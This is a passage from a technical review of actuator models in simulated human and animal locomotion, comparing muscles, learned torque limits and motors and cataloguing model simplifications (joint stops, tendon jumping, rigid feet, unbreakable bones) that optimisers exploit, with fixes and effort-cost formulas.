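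Jiang and colleagues tested the limits on a two-dimensional body that had to jump as high as possible from a crouch. It reached 1.27 m with explicit muscles, 1.26 m with learned limits, and 1.6 m with a fixed limit of 200 N·m at the hip, knee and ankle. With the fixed limit, the body folded its knee and ankle extremely far, which gave it a longer distance to accelerate over. In one such pose the knee motor delivered 163 N·m, but the knee torque in the closest feasible combination was only 102 N·m. This is a clear actuator fault, and the learned limits removed it. Jiang and colleagues concede that hand-tuned fixed limits might have given a better jump, but the tuning would have to be redone for every task.

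A second task, swinging from a bar and letting go, gave a similar result. The body left the bar with a forward speed of 2.87 m/s with muscles, 2.86 with learned limits and 3.74 with fixed limits. The optimiser was also faster with learned limits than with muscles, taking 1,115 seconds for the swing instead of 7,558.

The equivalence depends on the model's simplifications. Its tendons are rigid, so it cannot reproduce elastic recoil. It also ignores the activation lag, so the torque can jump between feasible values within a single time step, whereas two opposing muscles need about a tenth of a second to reverse it. The researchers suggest limiting how fast the torque can change as a substitute for the lag. Finally, the model assumes the activation pattern that uses the least energy, which rules out most co-contraction, the simultaneous activity of opposing muscles.

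### Learning speed and robustness

Wochner and colleagues tested whether muscles make a movement easier to learn. They gave an arm, a two-dimensional two-legged body and a three-dimensional full body either one motor or a pair of opposing muscles at each joint. One version of the arm also had two muscles that crossed both joints. They used the same reward and optimiser settings for both actuators and ran every experiment with five or eight random seeds.

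Muscle-driven models needed less training data and varied less between runs than torque-driven ones in precise reaching, squatting and hopping. Torque-driven models did better at tasks that needed one fast, strong movement, such as hitting a ball or jumping as high as possible. In hopping, some torque-driven runs eventually scored higher than the best muscle-driven run. An ideal motor has fewer limits than a muscle, so it makes sense that it does well at maximal efforts, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' jump. A higher score on such tasks does not show that the model is better.

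The muscle-driven arm also handled disturbances better. With a ball hanging from its hand on a cable, a load not used in training, the hand circled its target at a distance of about 3 cm, while the torque-driven arm oscillated strongly. Neither arm had trouble with a plain extra weight of 1.5 kg.

The force-velocity curve explains much of this stability. Suppose two equal muscles on opposite sides of a joint are both active at level a. If the joint starts to turn, one muscle lengthens and pulls harder, while the other shortens and pulls less. For slow movements the curve is close to 1 + 2V, so the two changes add up to a torque of about

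−4 a F₀ r θ̇ / ω_max

which is a damper whose strength the controller sets through the activation. If the knee in the previous section had an identical muscle on the other side, its damping would be 4 × 200 / 10.5 ≈ 76 N·m per rad/s at full activation, and about 8 at 10% activation. This damping acts at every simulation step, with no delay and no command from the policy.

Schumacher, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Control Emulated Muscles in Real Robots*, used the same relation to run simulated muscles on a real four-legged robot. Software computed the force of two virtual muscles per joint about 500 times per second, and an electric motor delivered the resulting torque. The damping had to stay modest because the software could not keep up otherwise. The motor oscillated strongly with the velocity scale at 0.66 but was stable at 0.36. A policy trained entirely in simulation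 then made the robot run.

In simulated tests of this robot on uneven ground, the muscle-driven policy fell least often, followed by the PD policy and then the torque policy. All three had been trained only on flat ground.

### Finding a gait without a demonstration

The same robot study gives some evidence about unphysical gaits because its walking reward was deliberately minimal. It consisted of a term for matching a target speed and a small penalty for abrupt changes in the commands, with no terms for the feet, posture or energy use. The PD policy learned to drag its feet close to the ground, which relies on the simulator's friction being exactly right. The torque policy lifted its feet but swung its legs almost to the joint limits. The muscle policy lifted its feet and stepped most regularly.

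These descriptions come from the best-behaved of ten training runs for each actuator, and the researchers did not score how natural the gaits were. Muscles were also not enough by themselves, because the policies the researchers had tuned for maximum reward were very jittery before they added the penalty on abrupt commands.

*FreeMusco* (2025) reports a larger difference for a humanoid. The training objective included terms for a target velocity, an upright trunk, a minimum pelvis height, low energy use and, on average, a posture near standing. The muscle-driven humanoid learned to walk. A torque-driven humanoid trained with the same objective could not keep its balance, and after manual tuning of its torque limits it took only very short, very rapid steps. The comparison is visual and covers one torque-driven body. Even with muscles, learning failed without the objective's guidance about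 posture.

Jiang and colleagues trained a three-dimensional humanoid to walk with a reward that specified no style. With fixed torque limits, it twisted widely about its vertical axis and moved its ankles at high frequency, using unnaturally large torques. Learned limits kept its torques feasible, and adding the learned effort function made its steps slower and longer. When effort had a low weight, the humanoid hopped with either set of limits. The learned limits made the hop look natural but did not turn it into a walk, because the hop came from penalizing effort too little, which torque limits cannot correct.

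Jiang and colleagues also trained a policy that commanded the muscles through a fast approximation of the muscle model. It walked at every effort weight that allowed learning at all but, unlike the learned-limit body, never learned to run. The researchers suspect that commanding torques narrows the search, since the policy chooses only among minimal-effort activation patterns instead of all possible ones.

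Later papers also report that muscles alone do not guarantee a human gait. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) notes that muscle-driven RL often produces gaits whose movement and forces differ from those of humans. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for muscle-driven bodies, cites a study in which activating muscles in coordinated groups gave more natural knee motion than commanding them freely.

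### A matched comparison on 129 people

*ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) trained policies to imitate 20 hours of recorded movement from 129 people, covering walking, running, standing, lateral movements, bending and jumping. Force plates had measured the ground reaction forces in these recordings, so Jammot and Özdil could check the policies' forces as well as their joint angles, and they rewarded the policies for matching both.

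Each person had a scaled skeleton without arms, and its masses, joint ranges and foot contacts were the same for every type of actuator. One version had torque motors at 15 joints. The muscle version had 80 Hill-type muscles with MuJoCo's rigid tendons, plus three motors in the lower back. Every policy sent commands 100 times per second and trained for two billion steps, with five random seeds.

The two policies were trained in similar but not identical ways. With the shared settings, the muscle policy stalled at a joint-angle error of 34 degrees, so Jammot and Özdil cut its learning rate to a third and removed a term that encourages exploration. The torque policy used a slightly different formula for the posture reward.

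The table shows results on recordings held back from training, though the policies were trained on other recordings of the same people. Survival is the average share of an episode that the body completed before it fell or the simulation failed. Force correlation measures how closely the vertical ground force followed the measured curve, with 1 as a perfect match. Torque jerk is how abruptly the joint torques changed, in N·m per kilogram of body mass per second. Each cell gives the muscle result first and the torque result second.

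| Activity | Survival (%) | Joint-angle error (°) | Force correlation | Torque jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 98.6 / 99.7 | 2.7 / 2.3 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 6.1 / 9.1 |
| Running | 99.7 / 99.8 | 3.8 / 3.5 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 13.0 / 19.8 |
| Standing | 93.2 / 99.6 | 2.1 / 2.3 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.6 / 1.6 |
| Lateral | 92.4 / 97.6 | 8.9 / 6.5 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 10.6 / 28.5 |
| Flexion | 68.2 / 96.8 | 12.3 / 4.6 | 0.62 / 0.73 | 3.7 / 14.1 |
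| Jumping | 56.4 / 78.9 | 13.2 / 7.6 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 7.4 / 25.8 |
| Mean | 84.8 / 95.4 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 6.9 / 16.5 |

In walking and running, muscles and joint torques were nearly equal in survival and joint angles, and muscles gave smoother torques. Muscles also gave better forces in running, where the error in vertical force was 0.15 body weights with muscles and 0.23 with joint torques, and the correlation for the forward-backward force was 0.80 with muscles and 0.58 with joint torques. Flexion and jumping account for about 80% of the muscles' deficit in average survival and joint-angle error, and about two thirds of their deficit in force correlation, where standing contributes as much as jumping.

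Jammot and Özdil suggest that activation lag may leave too little margin to recover when the load changes quickly, and that rigid tendons store no elastic energy, a limitation that Li, Wang and colleagues also met when simulating jumps. Missing elastic energy is a less convincing reason for the failures in flexion, where people don't usually rely on recoil. Deep bending moves muscles towards the ends of their operating range, where they are weak, so errors in the fitted muscle lengths could matter more than in walking. The experiment did not separate these causes.

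Undertraining is only a small part of the explanation. Doubling the training lowered the muscle policy's mean joint-angle error from 7.2 to 6.1 degrees but left its survival unchanged. A lack of varied data may also have contributed. Lateral movements, flexion and jumps made up only 16% of the training clips, and every actuator did worse on them than on walking.

The difference between the actuators shrank on 22 people who were not in the training data. The muscle policy survived 75.3% of an episode on average and the torque policy 79.2%, mainly because the torque policy lost much of its advantage in flexion and jumping. When training left out a whole activity, the muscle policy did far worse than the torque policy, surviving 63.9% of an episode against 79.3%.

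These results partly contradict Wochner and colleagues, who found that muscles made learning less sensitive to training settings. The models in that study mostly had two muscles per joint, so the policy only had to balance one against the other. With 80 muscles on 15 joints, and many muscles crossing two joints, the policy also has to learn which combinations are useful. Both findings can be true if damping from opposing muscles makes learning less sensitive to training settings, while a large number of muscles makes it harder.

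Jammot and Özdil's own controller gave a better overall result than either actuator. It survived 96.9% of an episode on average, with a joint-angle error of 2.3 degrees. The controller sets a target angle for each joint and varies the stiffness and damping of the joint's virtual spring and damper over time, with a 50 ms lag that imitates muscle activation. Like a muscle, it reacts to disturbances between commands, but it has only 45 commands to learn and no muscle parameters to fit.

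The experiment measures fidelity to human movement, but it cannot show which actuator better prevents exploits, because the reward already specified a human motion and force for every moment. A cartwheeling body would have received almost no reward with either actuator. The torque policy's good scores therefore show that ideal motors can reproduce a human gait when given one, but not that they would produce one without a reference. Likewise, the muscles' failures in jumping do not show how well muscles prevent unphysical gaits.

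Imitation can even hide unphysical forces. Jammot and Özdil also tested SimPoE, an older imitation controller that can push directly on the pelvis with a force that comes from no joint or contact. SimPoE survived nearly as often as the best controllers. The push supplied more than half of the sideways force, and survival fell from 96% to 85% without it.

### Energy penalties on bodies without muscles

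Some of the benefits credited to muscles may come from the energy cost that usually accompanies them. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested such a cost on a four-legged robot with 12 electric motors. Its reward had three terms:

r = r_forward − 0.04 Σ τ_j θ̇_j + r_alive

The first term of the reward favoured moving straight ahead at a chosen speed, the second penalised the motors' mechanical power summed over the joints, and the third was a bonus for staying up. The reward prescribed no foot pattern. The researchers trained the robot on slightly uneven ground so that it would have to lift its feet.

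Three gaits emerged in separate training runs: a walk at 0.375 m/s, a trot at 0.9 m/s and a bounce with a flight phase at 1.5 m/s. The researchers compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, v²/(g h), where v is speed and h is hip height. Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11, compared with 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep at their gait transitions.

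The walk used about 65% less energy per metre than a controller with a hand-specified walking pattern, the trot 47% less, and the bounce only 3% less. Foot slip, joint speed and abrupt torque changes also fell during training, although the reward did not include them.

A body without muscles can therefore learn animal-like gaits if it has a target speed, ground that makes it hard to drag its feet, and a penalty on energy use. This does not transfer directly to the half-cheetah, whose reward keeps increasing with speed. A single policy for all speeds also failed at first, learning only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds where trotting wastes energy.

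Mechanical power is easy to compute, but the result depends on the formula. If the hip supplies 100 W while the knee absorbs 100 W, the signed sum that Fu and colleagues used is zero, the sum of absolute values is 200 W, and the sum of positive power alone is 100 W. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) argues against the absolute sum because a humanoid has to absorb energy to steady its trunk. It penalises only positive work.

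None of these formulas penalises holding a load still, since a joint that does not move has no mechanical power. A body could therefore stand on deeply bent knees without penalty, although a real muscle would have to stay active. The knee muscle of the previous section needs half of its full activation to hold 100 N·m at 100 degrees. Penalising torque fixes this but ignores the help a body gets from passive tissue and the weakness of muscles at some angles. When Jiang and colleagues made a body swing from a bar to a fixed distance, the version with a torque penalty tended to bend its knees actively, while the version with the learned effort function let its shins swing more passively.

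An energy penalty can also be too weak or too strong. *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, reports that designers often keep such penalties small to avoid disturbing the main task, and that the penalties then barely reduce excess torque. Jammot and Özdil had to drop the joint-power penalty from another older imitation controller, PHC, because in running it made the reward for each timestep negative, so the best policy was to end the episode as early as possible.

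Other penalties and rewards can also save energy without muscles. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, rewarded a robot for how well it passively softened impacts. Its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of distance and weight, improved by up to 32%. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) reports that energy and stability rewards can produce stable walking without recordings, but that they are laborious to design and the style of movement remains inconsistent.

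### Criteria for choosing

The purpose of the simulation should decide, because each actuator removes different faults.

| Purpose | Suitable actuator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting muscle forces, or the effect of weakness or surgery on a muscle | Explicit muscles | A joint torque does not say which muscle produced it |
| Sprinting or maximal jumping by a human body | Muscles with compliant tendons | Fixed torque limits overestimate performance, and rigid tendons cannot return energy |
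| Finding a plausible walk for an animated human | Muscles, or motors with learned torque limits and an effort cost | Both restrict the torques, and the effort cost discourages hopping |
| Reproducing recorded motion and ground forces | Target angles with adjustable stiffness and damping | Most accurate in the comparison on 129 people, and easier to train than muscles |
| Controlling a robot | The robot's real motor limits, with an energy penalty | Human muscle limits do not apply to its motors |

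Computing time is less of a reason to choose torques than it used to be. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues needed 7.5 minutes per training iteration with explicit muscles and 30 seconds with torques. In 2026, Jammot and Özdil trained a muscle policy in 1.8 hours and a torque policy in 1.3 hours on one graphics processor. Muscle paths, lengths and strengths still have to be fitted, and a badly fitted muscle can be worse than a sensible torque limit. Compliant tendons also still need the small time steps described earlier.

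Before adding muscles to an existing torque-driven model, a modeller can check whether they would help by recording the angle, speed and torque of every joint during the learned gait and testing whether a muscle model could have produced those torques. If it could not, the gait has an actuator fault, and muscles or learned limits should remove it. If it could, and the gait is still strange, the fault lies in the cost function or the simulator. Activation lag needs a separate check, because each torque in a sequence can be feasible even if the changes between them are too fast for any muscle.

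## Finding the simplifications an optimiser can exploit

A muscle model limits only the forces that muscles produce. A simulated body also receives forces from its joint stops, from the ground, from its own limbs when they touch, and from the rigid links between its segments. Most models put no limit on these forces, and an effort cost ignores them, so a gait that relies on them scores well. Other simplifications distort the muscles, for example where their paths cross bone. Researchers have observed simulated bodies exploiting several of these simplifications, but other exploits have so far only been predicted from the equations.

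### Joint stops that carry weight for free

A joint stop keeps a joint within its range. Simulators usually model it as a stiff spring that acts only once the joint passes its limit. No muscle has to be active, so leaning on the stop takes no effort.

Suppose a 70 kg body stands on one leg and the ground pushes up with about 700 N. If the line of this force passes 3 cm behind the knee, it applies a bending moment of 700 × 0.03 = 21 N·m to the joint. The knee muscle from the earlier example can produce 136 N·m at 20 degrees, so it needs about 15% activation to resist. If the knee bends slightly backwards, so that the line passes 3 cm in front of it, the force presses the joint against its stop. The stop then supplies the 21 N·m and the muscle needs no activation.

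In the 2023 walking study by Schumacher and colleagues, the simulated walkers saved muscle activity by massively over-extending the knee to keep the leg straight. This is easy to detect by logging the torque from the knee's joint stop, which stays above zero through much of stance while the muscles that straighten the knee are nearly inactive. In a natural walk it is close to zero, so any sustained stop torque is suspicious.

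The usual fix is to penalise the torque from the joint stop. Schumacher and colleagues also tried penalising how far the joint rotated past its limit, but this did not improve the gait, probably because a stiff stop can carry a large load while the angle barely changes.

The position of the stop matters too. In *DEP-RL* (Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues, 2022), a two-dimensional human body with 18 muscles received a reward of 1 at every step in which its centre of mass was higher than 1.08 m. The reward was meant to produce hopping, and did so in four of five training runs. In the fifth, the body learned to raise its centre of mass by lifting one leg above its shoulders. Few people could do this while standing, because the muscles at the back of the thigh would stop the leg much earlier. This policy also failed when the researchers added slopes and a drop to the ground, whereas the hopping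 policies performed well. Testing a policy on unfamiliar ground can therefore reveal an odd posture that its score on flat ground does not.

### Muscle paths that jump across bone

A simulator represents a muscle that passes over a joint as a line wrapped around simple shapes. In some postures the shortest route around a shape switches from one side to the other, and the line jumps, whereas a real muscle would slide smoothly across the bone. Modellers call this tendon jumping, although the whole path jumps, including the part that represents muscle fibres.

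A jump in a muscle's path can change its moment arm instantly. If a muscle pulls with 1,000 N and its moment arm switches from 4 cm to −1 cm, its torque goes from 40 N·m to −10 N·m within one time step. Activation lag normally prevents such a reversal, but it has no effect here because the activation has not changed. A jump can also supply extra work. If the path suddenly becomes 5 mm longer, the muscle can shorten through those 5 mm a second time and deliver 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 J more than its anatomy allows.

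Li and colleagues looked for such jumps while building MuscleMimic, their system for training muscle-driven bodies on recorded motion. They checked each muscle's moment arm across the range of its joint. Wherever the curve was discontinuous, they adjusted the wrapping shapes by hand until it was smooth. Most of the work was at the shoulder, where several joints have to move together. They fixed about 150 jumps and left-right asymmetries from the earlier MyoSuite arm and leg models, then compared the moment arms with measurements from cadavers and medical scans.

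They also wrote an automatic detector. For each path, it computes the change in length from one frame to the next as a fraction of the rest length:

ΔL(t) = |L(t) − L(t−1)| / L₀

Here L is the length of the path and L₀ its rest length, not the optimal fibre length of the earlier formulas. The detector also keeps a running average of ΔL, in which each new frame has a weight of 1%. It reports a jump when

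ΔL(t) > max(10 × running average, 0.001)

For a path 30 cm long, the lower limit is 0.3 mm per frame. At 100 frames per second, a muscle with a moment arm of 4 cm reaches this limit at a slow joint speed of 0.75 radians per second, so detection depends mostly on the comparison with the running average. That comparison also causes false alarms, because a limb that moves fast after being still exceeds its own recent average. Li and colleagues note that very rapid movements, such as a push of the elbow, can trigger the detector without any jump.

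They fitted recorded human motion to the model's skeleton with two methods and applied the detector to the results of each. One method pulls points on the simulated body towards the recorded positions and does not strictly enforce the joint limits. The other enforces the limits and the couplings between joints. The table shows the share of motions in which the detector found a jump.

| Recorded motions | Limits not enforced | Limits enforced |
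|---|---|---|
| Walking, turning and running (972) | 30.1% | 3.2% |
| Transitions (110) | 62.7% | 60.0% |
| ACCAD, including kicks and crawling (252) | 79.0% | 52.8% |
| Selection from BioMotionLab (687) | 53.9% | 16.0% |

Many of the jumps in ordinary walking and running therefore came from postures outside the joints' range, where nobody had checked the muscle wrapping. Enforcing the joint limits helped much less with kicks and crawling, although some of the jumps detected in those movements may be false alarms.

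These jumps were in the reference motions, and Li and colleagues do not report a policy that exploited one. It is a prediction from the equations that a policy could do so, and it would be easy to test by running the same detector on a trained policy's movements.

Another repair removes wrapping from the simulation by replacing the muscle paths with polynomials of the joint angles. Falisse, Afschrift and De Groote (2022) did this in *Modeling toes contributes to realistic stance knee mechanics*, mainly for speed. A polynomial cannot jump, but it can be badly wrong outside the range of angles used to fit it, so the method depends on the joint limits holding.

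### Rigid tendons and the fivefold force

Li and colleagues multiplied every muscle's force by five to get vertical jumps with rigid tendons, so the mismatch with real muscle came from the model's design rather than from anything the policy learned.

The fivefold increase in muscle strength is much larger than the deficit it makes up for. The tendon in the earlier example stores about 25 J. A muscle with a maximum force of 5,000 N that shortens by 5 cm can do at most 250 J of work, and one five times as strong can do up to 1,250 J, which is 1,000 J more. Real tendons also let the muscle fibres work at slower speeds, so the true deficit is more than 25 J, but probably less than 1,000 J.

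The scaling weakens both the power limit and the effort penalty that muscles were supposed to provide. Five times the force raises the maximum power of the knee muscle in the earlier example from about 310 W to 1,550 W. A muscle that needed full activation for a given torque now needs only 20%, so for the same movement an effort term based on squared activation falls to a 25th of its value, and one based on cubed activation to a 125th. A body with scaled muscles can therefore move wastefully with almost no penalty, even if the weight of the effort term is unchanged.

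Scaling up muscle strength so that a model can jump can produce joint torques higher than people can produce in strength tests. A modeller who needs jumps has better options, such as a simulator with compliant tendons. If rigid tendons are unavoidable, it is safer to scale only the muscles with long, springy tendons, to keep the scaling out of walking simulations, and to report it.

Muscle strength varies between models even without deliberate scaling, so a fast gait may reflect high strength values in the model. Before comparing maximum running speeds, Schumacher and colleagues had to equalise the muscle forces of their Hyfydy and MuJoCo bodies, because the Hyfydy bodies used weaker muscles.

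Li and colleagues also found a loophole in their rule for ending an episode, which normally applied when the pelvis was more than 0.5 m from its recorded position. Few people raise the pelvis that far in a vertical jump, so a body could often finish the recording without leaving the ground. The team tightened the rule to encourage lift-off and recommends doing so for very dynamic motions so that policies cannot skip the difficult part.

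### Legs that collide

If the simulator ignores contact between the legs, they can pass through each other, so the body can place its feet in ways that real legs would obstruct. If the simulator computes the contact, the legs can push on each other.

Schumacher and colleagues met the second problem when they trained their simulated bodies to run as fast as possible. They rewarded the speed of the centre of mass and did not penalise effort. The policies often made the body cross its legs and knock them together, so that it hopped instead of running. Contact between the legs cannot push the body forward, because the forces the legs exert on each other cancel. The contact probably helped by holding the legs together, which would otherwise have taken coordinated work by the hip muscles.

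The researchers fixed this by penalising the forces between the limbs. A similar penalty brought no improvement in the walking task, presumably because the walkers did not rely on limb contact. Falisse and colleagues instead used a hard constraint to stop the limbs from colliding. A modeller can detect the problem by logging the contact force between the legs, which should be zero in normal walking and running.

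Hopping can result from a poor search rather than a gap in the body model. In *DEP-RL*, some training runs of an ostrich with 120 muscles settled on a hopping gait that was slower than the running gait other policies found. *DEP-RL* improved the search by occasionally letting a second controller move the muscles in coordinated patterns. On the two-dimensional human model, all five training runs with this method produced a gait with alternating legs, compared with one of five without it, and alternating was faster. If a better search finds a faster running gait, the hop was only a poor local optimum and needs no penalty.

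### Feet without toes

Many models treat the foot as one rigid block, which can transmit any torque between the heel and the tip of the toes without any muscle using energy. Falisse and colleagues used trajectory optimisation of walking at a fixed speed to test how much this matters. Their model had 92 muscles and compliant tendons. The cost function combined metabolic energy, muscle activation, joint accelerations and passive joint torques. One version of the model had toe joints with a damper and a spring of 25 N·m per radian, and the other had its toes welded in place.

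The table compares both versions with recordings of one woman walking at about 1.33 m/s. The first four rows give the root mean squared error during stance.

| | Toes locked | Toes free |
|---|---|---|
| Error in knee angle | 6.8° | 5.3° |
| Error in knee torque | 17.8 N·m | 10.6 N·m |
| Error in ankle angle | 7.5° | 8.2° |
| Error in ankle torque | 17.0 N·m | 6.2 N·m |
| First peak of vertical force (measured: 620 N) | 761 N | 725 N |
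| Metabolic cost of transport (measured in other people: 3.35 J/kg/m) | 3.93 J/kg/m | 4.22 J/kg/m |

With locked toes, the body walked with its knee too straight. Early in stance, the ground force passed close to the centre of the knee, so the muscles that straighten the knee had little to do. With free toes, the force passed behind the knee, the knee bent more and those muscles worked harder. The straight knee looks like the result of leaning on a joint stop, but the locked toes caused it, and a penalty at the knee would only have hidden the problem.

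Freeing the toes raised the metabolic cost by about 7%, which fits the idea that the rigid foot had helped the model at no metabolic cost. The increase also moved the simulated cost further from the measured value, though errors in the energy model may explain part of the gap between the two.

### Bones that cannot break

Simulated bones are rigid and never fail, so a search for speed can produce gaits that would fracture a real skeleton. The clearest evidence comes from dinosaurs, because their simulated gaits can't be checked against living ones. According to the review *Reconstructing dinosaur locomotion*, Sellers and colleagues were the first to build full muscle-driven models of dinosaurs and search for their fastest gaits. The same method gave speeds close to those observed in living animals such as the ostrich.

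*Virtual Palaeontology* (Sellers, Manning and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to *Edmontosaurus*, a large plant-eating dinosaur. The search rewarded speed alone, and hopping was one of the gaits it produced. The researchers then calculated the load on the bones. The University of Manchester's *Dinosaurs hop, skip and jump into 21st century* reports that hopping came out worst and would have destroyed the animal's skeleton, and that running on two legs was probably the best compromise between performance and load. The bone loads ruled out hopping only after the search had finished, so they did not steer it towards safer gaits.

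Sellers, Pond and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the running abilities of Tyrannosaurus rex using stress-constrained multibody dynamic analysis*, included a limit on bone stress in the search itself. They first recalculated the bone stresses in their older running models. The ostrich's were well within safe values, but those of the much larger *T. rex* would probably have exceeded the strength of bone, about 200 megapascals (MPa), even though the method had passed its test on living animals.

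To measure stress, they cut each long leg bone in the model in half and rejoined the halves with a fixed joint. The simulator reports the force F along the bone and the bending moment M at that joint. For bending in one plane, the highest stress is

σ = F / A + M c / I

where A is the cross-sectional area of the bone, c is the distance from its centre line to its surface and I describes how well its cross-section resists bending. (The researchers used a more general version for irregular bones.) Take a tube with an outer radius of 14 mm and an inner radius of 7 mm, roughly the size of a human thigh bone. A force of 2,000 N along it causes a stress of only 4 MPa, but a bending moment of 100 N·m causes 50 MPa. Bending dominated in *T. rex* too, and the bones of the midfoot carried the highest stress at high speed.

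Any gait whose stress exceeded a chosen limit failed. The researchers repeated the search with different limits, in more than 200 optimisation runs. Limits above 200 MPa made no difference, and the simulated animal ran at 7.7 m/s. Below 150 MPa, its top speed dropped rapidly. At 100 MPa, which is half the strength of bone and a common safety margin in animals, the Froude number was 1.0. That is roughly the highest value for walking, because a body vaulting over a stiff leg any faster would leave the ground. At this stress limit, the simulated animal always had a foot on the ground.

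The researchers deliberately gave the model as much muscle as was plausible, half its body mass. A more accurate muscle model might have changed the 7.7 m/s figure, but the researchers needed the stress limit to tell that the skeleton was unsafe at that speed. Models of human gait rarely include such a limit. Schumacher and colleagues penalise vertical ground forces above 1.2 times body weight, which discourages hard landings but does not measure the load that muscles put on the bones.

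### Loopholes that the equations predict

Other simplifications offer an advantage on paper. The table lists four, with a check for each.

| Simplification | How a controller could profit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Passive muscle force is free under a cost based on activation | The body hangs on stretched muscles | Log the passive share of each muscle's force |
| Ideal motors remain at the arms or the back of a muscle-driven body | The motors supply power that muscles could not | Compare the motors' power with that of the muscles |
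| A neural network replaces the true torque limits | The policy moves into states that the network never saw in training | Count how often the body leaves the training range |
| A filter smooths the bone stress before the test | The body hides high stress in very short impacts | Inspect the unfiltered stress |

The passive-force loophole hardly exists with MuJoCo's default operating range, but refitting the muscles to an anatomical model can open it.

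Muscle-driven bodies often still have some motors. Falisse and colleagues used eight, at the shoulders and elbows, and included the motor commands in the cost function, which is a sensible precaution.

The learned torque limits of Jiang and colleagues illustrate the third entry. Their training data covered knee speeds up to 10 radians per second and knee torques up to 250 N·m, and the network extrapolates outside these ranges. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the size of the correction the limits made, which discourages the policy from outputting impossible torques.

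The *T. rex* study smoothed the stress with a 5 Hz filter to make up for the missing soft tissue. A filter of that type passes only about 4% of a component at 25 Hz, so an impact lasting a few hundredths of a second would largely disappear.

A hidden force may also come from a default value. *DEP-RL* reports that the ostrich model it used applied a default stiffness to every joint, including the virtual joints that connect the body to the world, so a weak spring was pulling the bird back to its starting point. With the spring removed, an existing algorithm scored about 4,000, whereas the original study had reported no more than about 2,000. This spring slowed the body down, but an optimiser could have exploited one that pulled forward. Newton's second law can be used to detect either kind, because body mass times the acceleration of the centre of mass must equal gravity plus the ground reaction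 force, and any remainder comes from a force that should not be there.

### Whether more detail closes the gaps

Adding a limit to the model, such as a maximum bone stress, only removes available gaits, so it can never raise the best possible score. Adding a joint, spring or muscle changes the body itself, which can raise or lower that score. Each new part also adds parameters that somebody has to estimate.

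Before adding toes to their model, Falisse and colleagues moved some mass from the trunk to the legs and raised the foot's contact points with the ground by about 1 cm. These two changes cut the error in knee angle from 10.2 to 6.8 degrees, more than adding toes did afterwards. A model whose knee angle depends so heavily on a centimetre at the sole is a poor basis for predictions. Once the model had toes, however, the same changes made almost no difference. The toes made the result less sensitive to other modelling errors, which is a better argument for including them than the lower error itself.

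The ankle did not benefit, so the researchers made the Achilles tendon more compliant. At 40% of its normal stiffness, the error in ankle angle fell from 8.2 to 6.3 degrees, but the errors in knee and ankle torque grew by 2 to 3 N·m. Softer tendons than that changed the whole gait. When the toe joint had less damping, reducing tendon stiffness by little more than 20% was enough to change it. These two parameters interact and are both hard to measure, and the researchers warn that such interactions multiply as models become more complex. Their results also rest on one person's data and one cost function, and they concede that the straight and the bent knee may both be local optima.

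Adding muscles did not make the gait more human in Schumacher and colleagues' simulations either. Their 22-muscle body and their two-dimensional 18-muscle body both walked more like a human than their bodies with 80 and 90 muscles. The 18-muscle body matched human recordings for 67% of the gait cycle. The optimiser found gaits with similar average effort in all four bodies, between 0.013 and 0.017 when measured as cubed muscle activity. The simulator and foot shape also varied, so the number of muscles may not be the only reason the more detailed bodies walked less like a human.

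Adding detail to a model therefore reduces its error when the detail replaces a force that no muscle was producing, as the toe joint did. Other detail may only move the error to another joint. A modeller can find out what a gait relies on by logging every force that no muscle produces, then correct the largest first. The next step is to vary each uncertain parameter within its plausible range and optimise again. If a one-centimetre change at the sole or a softer tendon produces a different gait, measuring that parameter will help more than adding another muscle.

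## Choosing an effort cost

An effort cost is meant to discourage wasteful gaits, such as hopping, that muscles still allow. Modellers often compute it from activations, which every muscle-driven simulation already stores, whereas a metabolic cost needs an additional model of heat and work. Denayer and colleagues found that 43% of papers used powers of activation and 40% used metabolic cost or cost of transport. Papers often combined these measures.

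### Activations raised to a power

Ackermann and van den Bogert (2010), in *Optimality Principles for Model-Based Prediction of Human Gait*, used a general formula that covers most activation-based costs:

J = (1 / Σ wᵢ) · (1 / T) · Σ wᵢ ∫ aᵢᵖ dt

Here aᵢ is the activation of muscle i, wᵢ is its weight, p is the exponent and T is the duration of the gait cycle. The weights are either all 1 or equal to the muscle volumes.

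Dividing by T gives effort per unit time. Many modellers divide by distance instead, which makes a difference only when the controller chooses the speed. Suppose effort per second grows with speed v as c₀ + c₁v². Effort per second is then lowest at v = 0, but effort per metre is c₀/v + c₁v, which is lowest at v = √(c₀/c₁). An RL reward that subtracts effort at every time step penalises effort per unit time, so it needs a separate term that rewards moving.

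The exponent determines how muscles share a load. The table compares two ways for a pair of equal muscles to produce the same torque, one that requires their activations to add up to 1.

| Exponent p | Even split (0.5, 0.5) | Uneven split (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.107 |

At p = 1 the even and uneven splits have the same cost, so minimising it favours neither. The uneven split's cost is 1.36 times the even split's at p = 2, about twice at p = 3 and 55 times at p = 10. As p grows, the muscle with the highest activation dominates the sum, and minimising the cost approaches minimising the highest activation in the body.

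Real muscles differ in strength. If muscle i can produce a torque of at most cᵢ in the current posture, the cheapest way to produce a given total torque, for p above 1 and with no muscle at its limit, is

aᵢ ∝ (cᵢ / wᵢ)^(1/(p−1))

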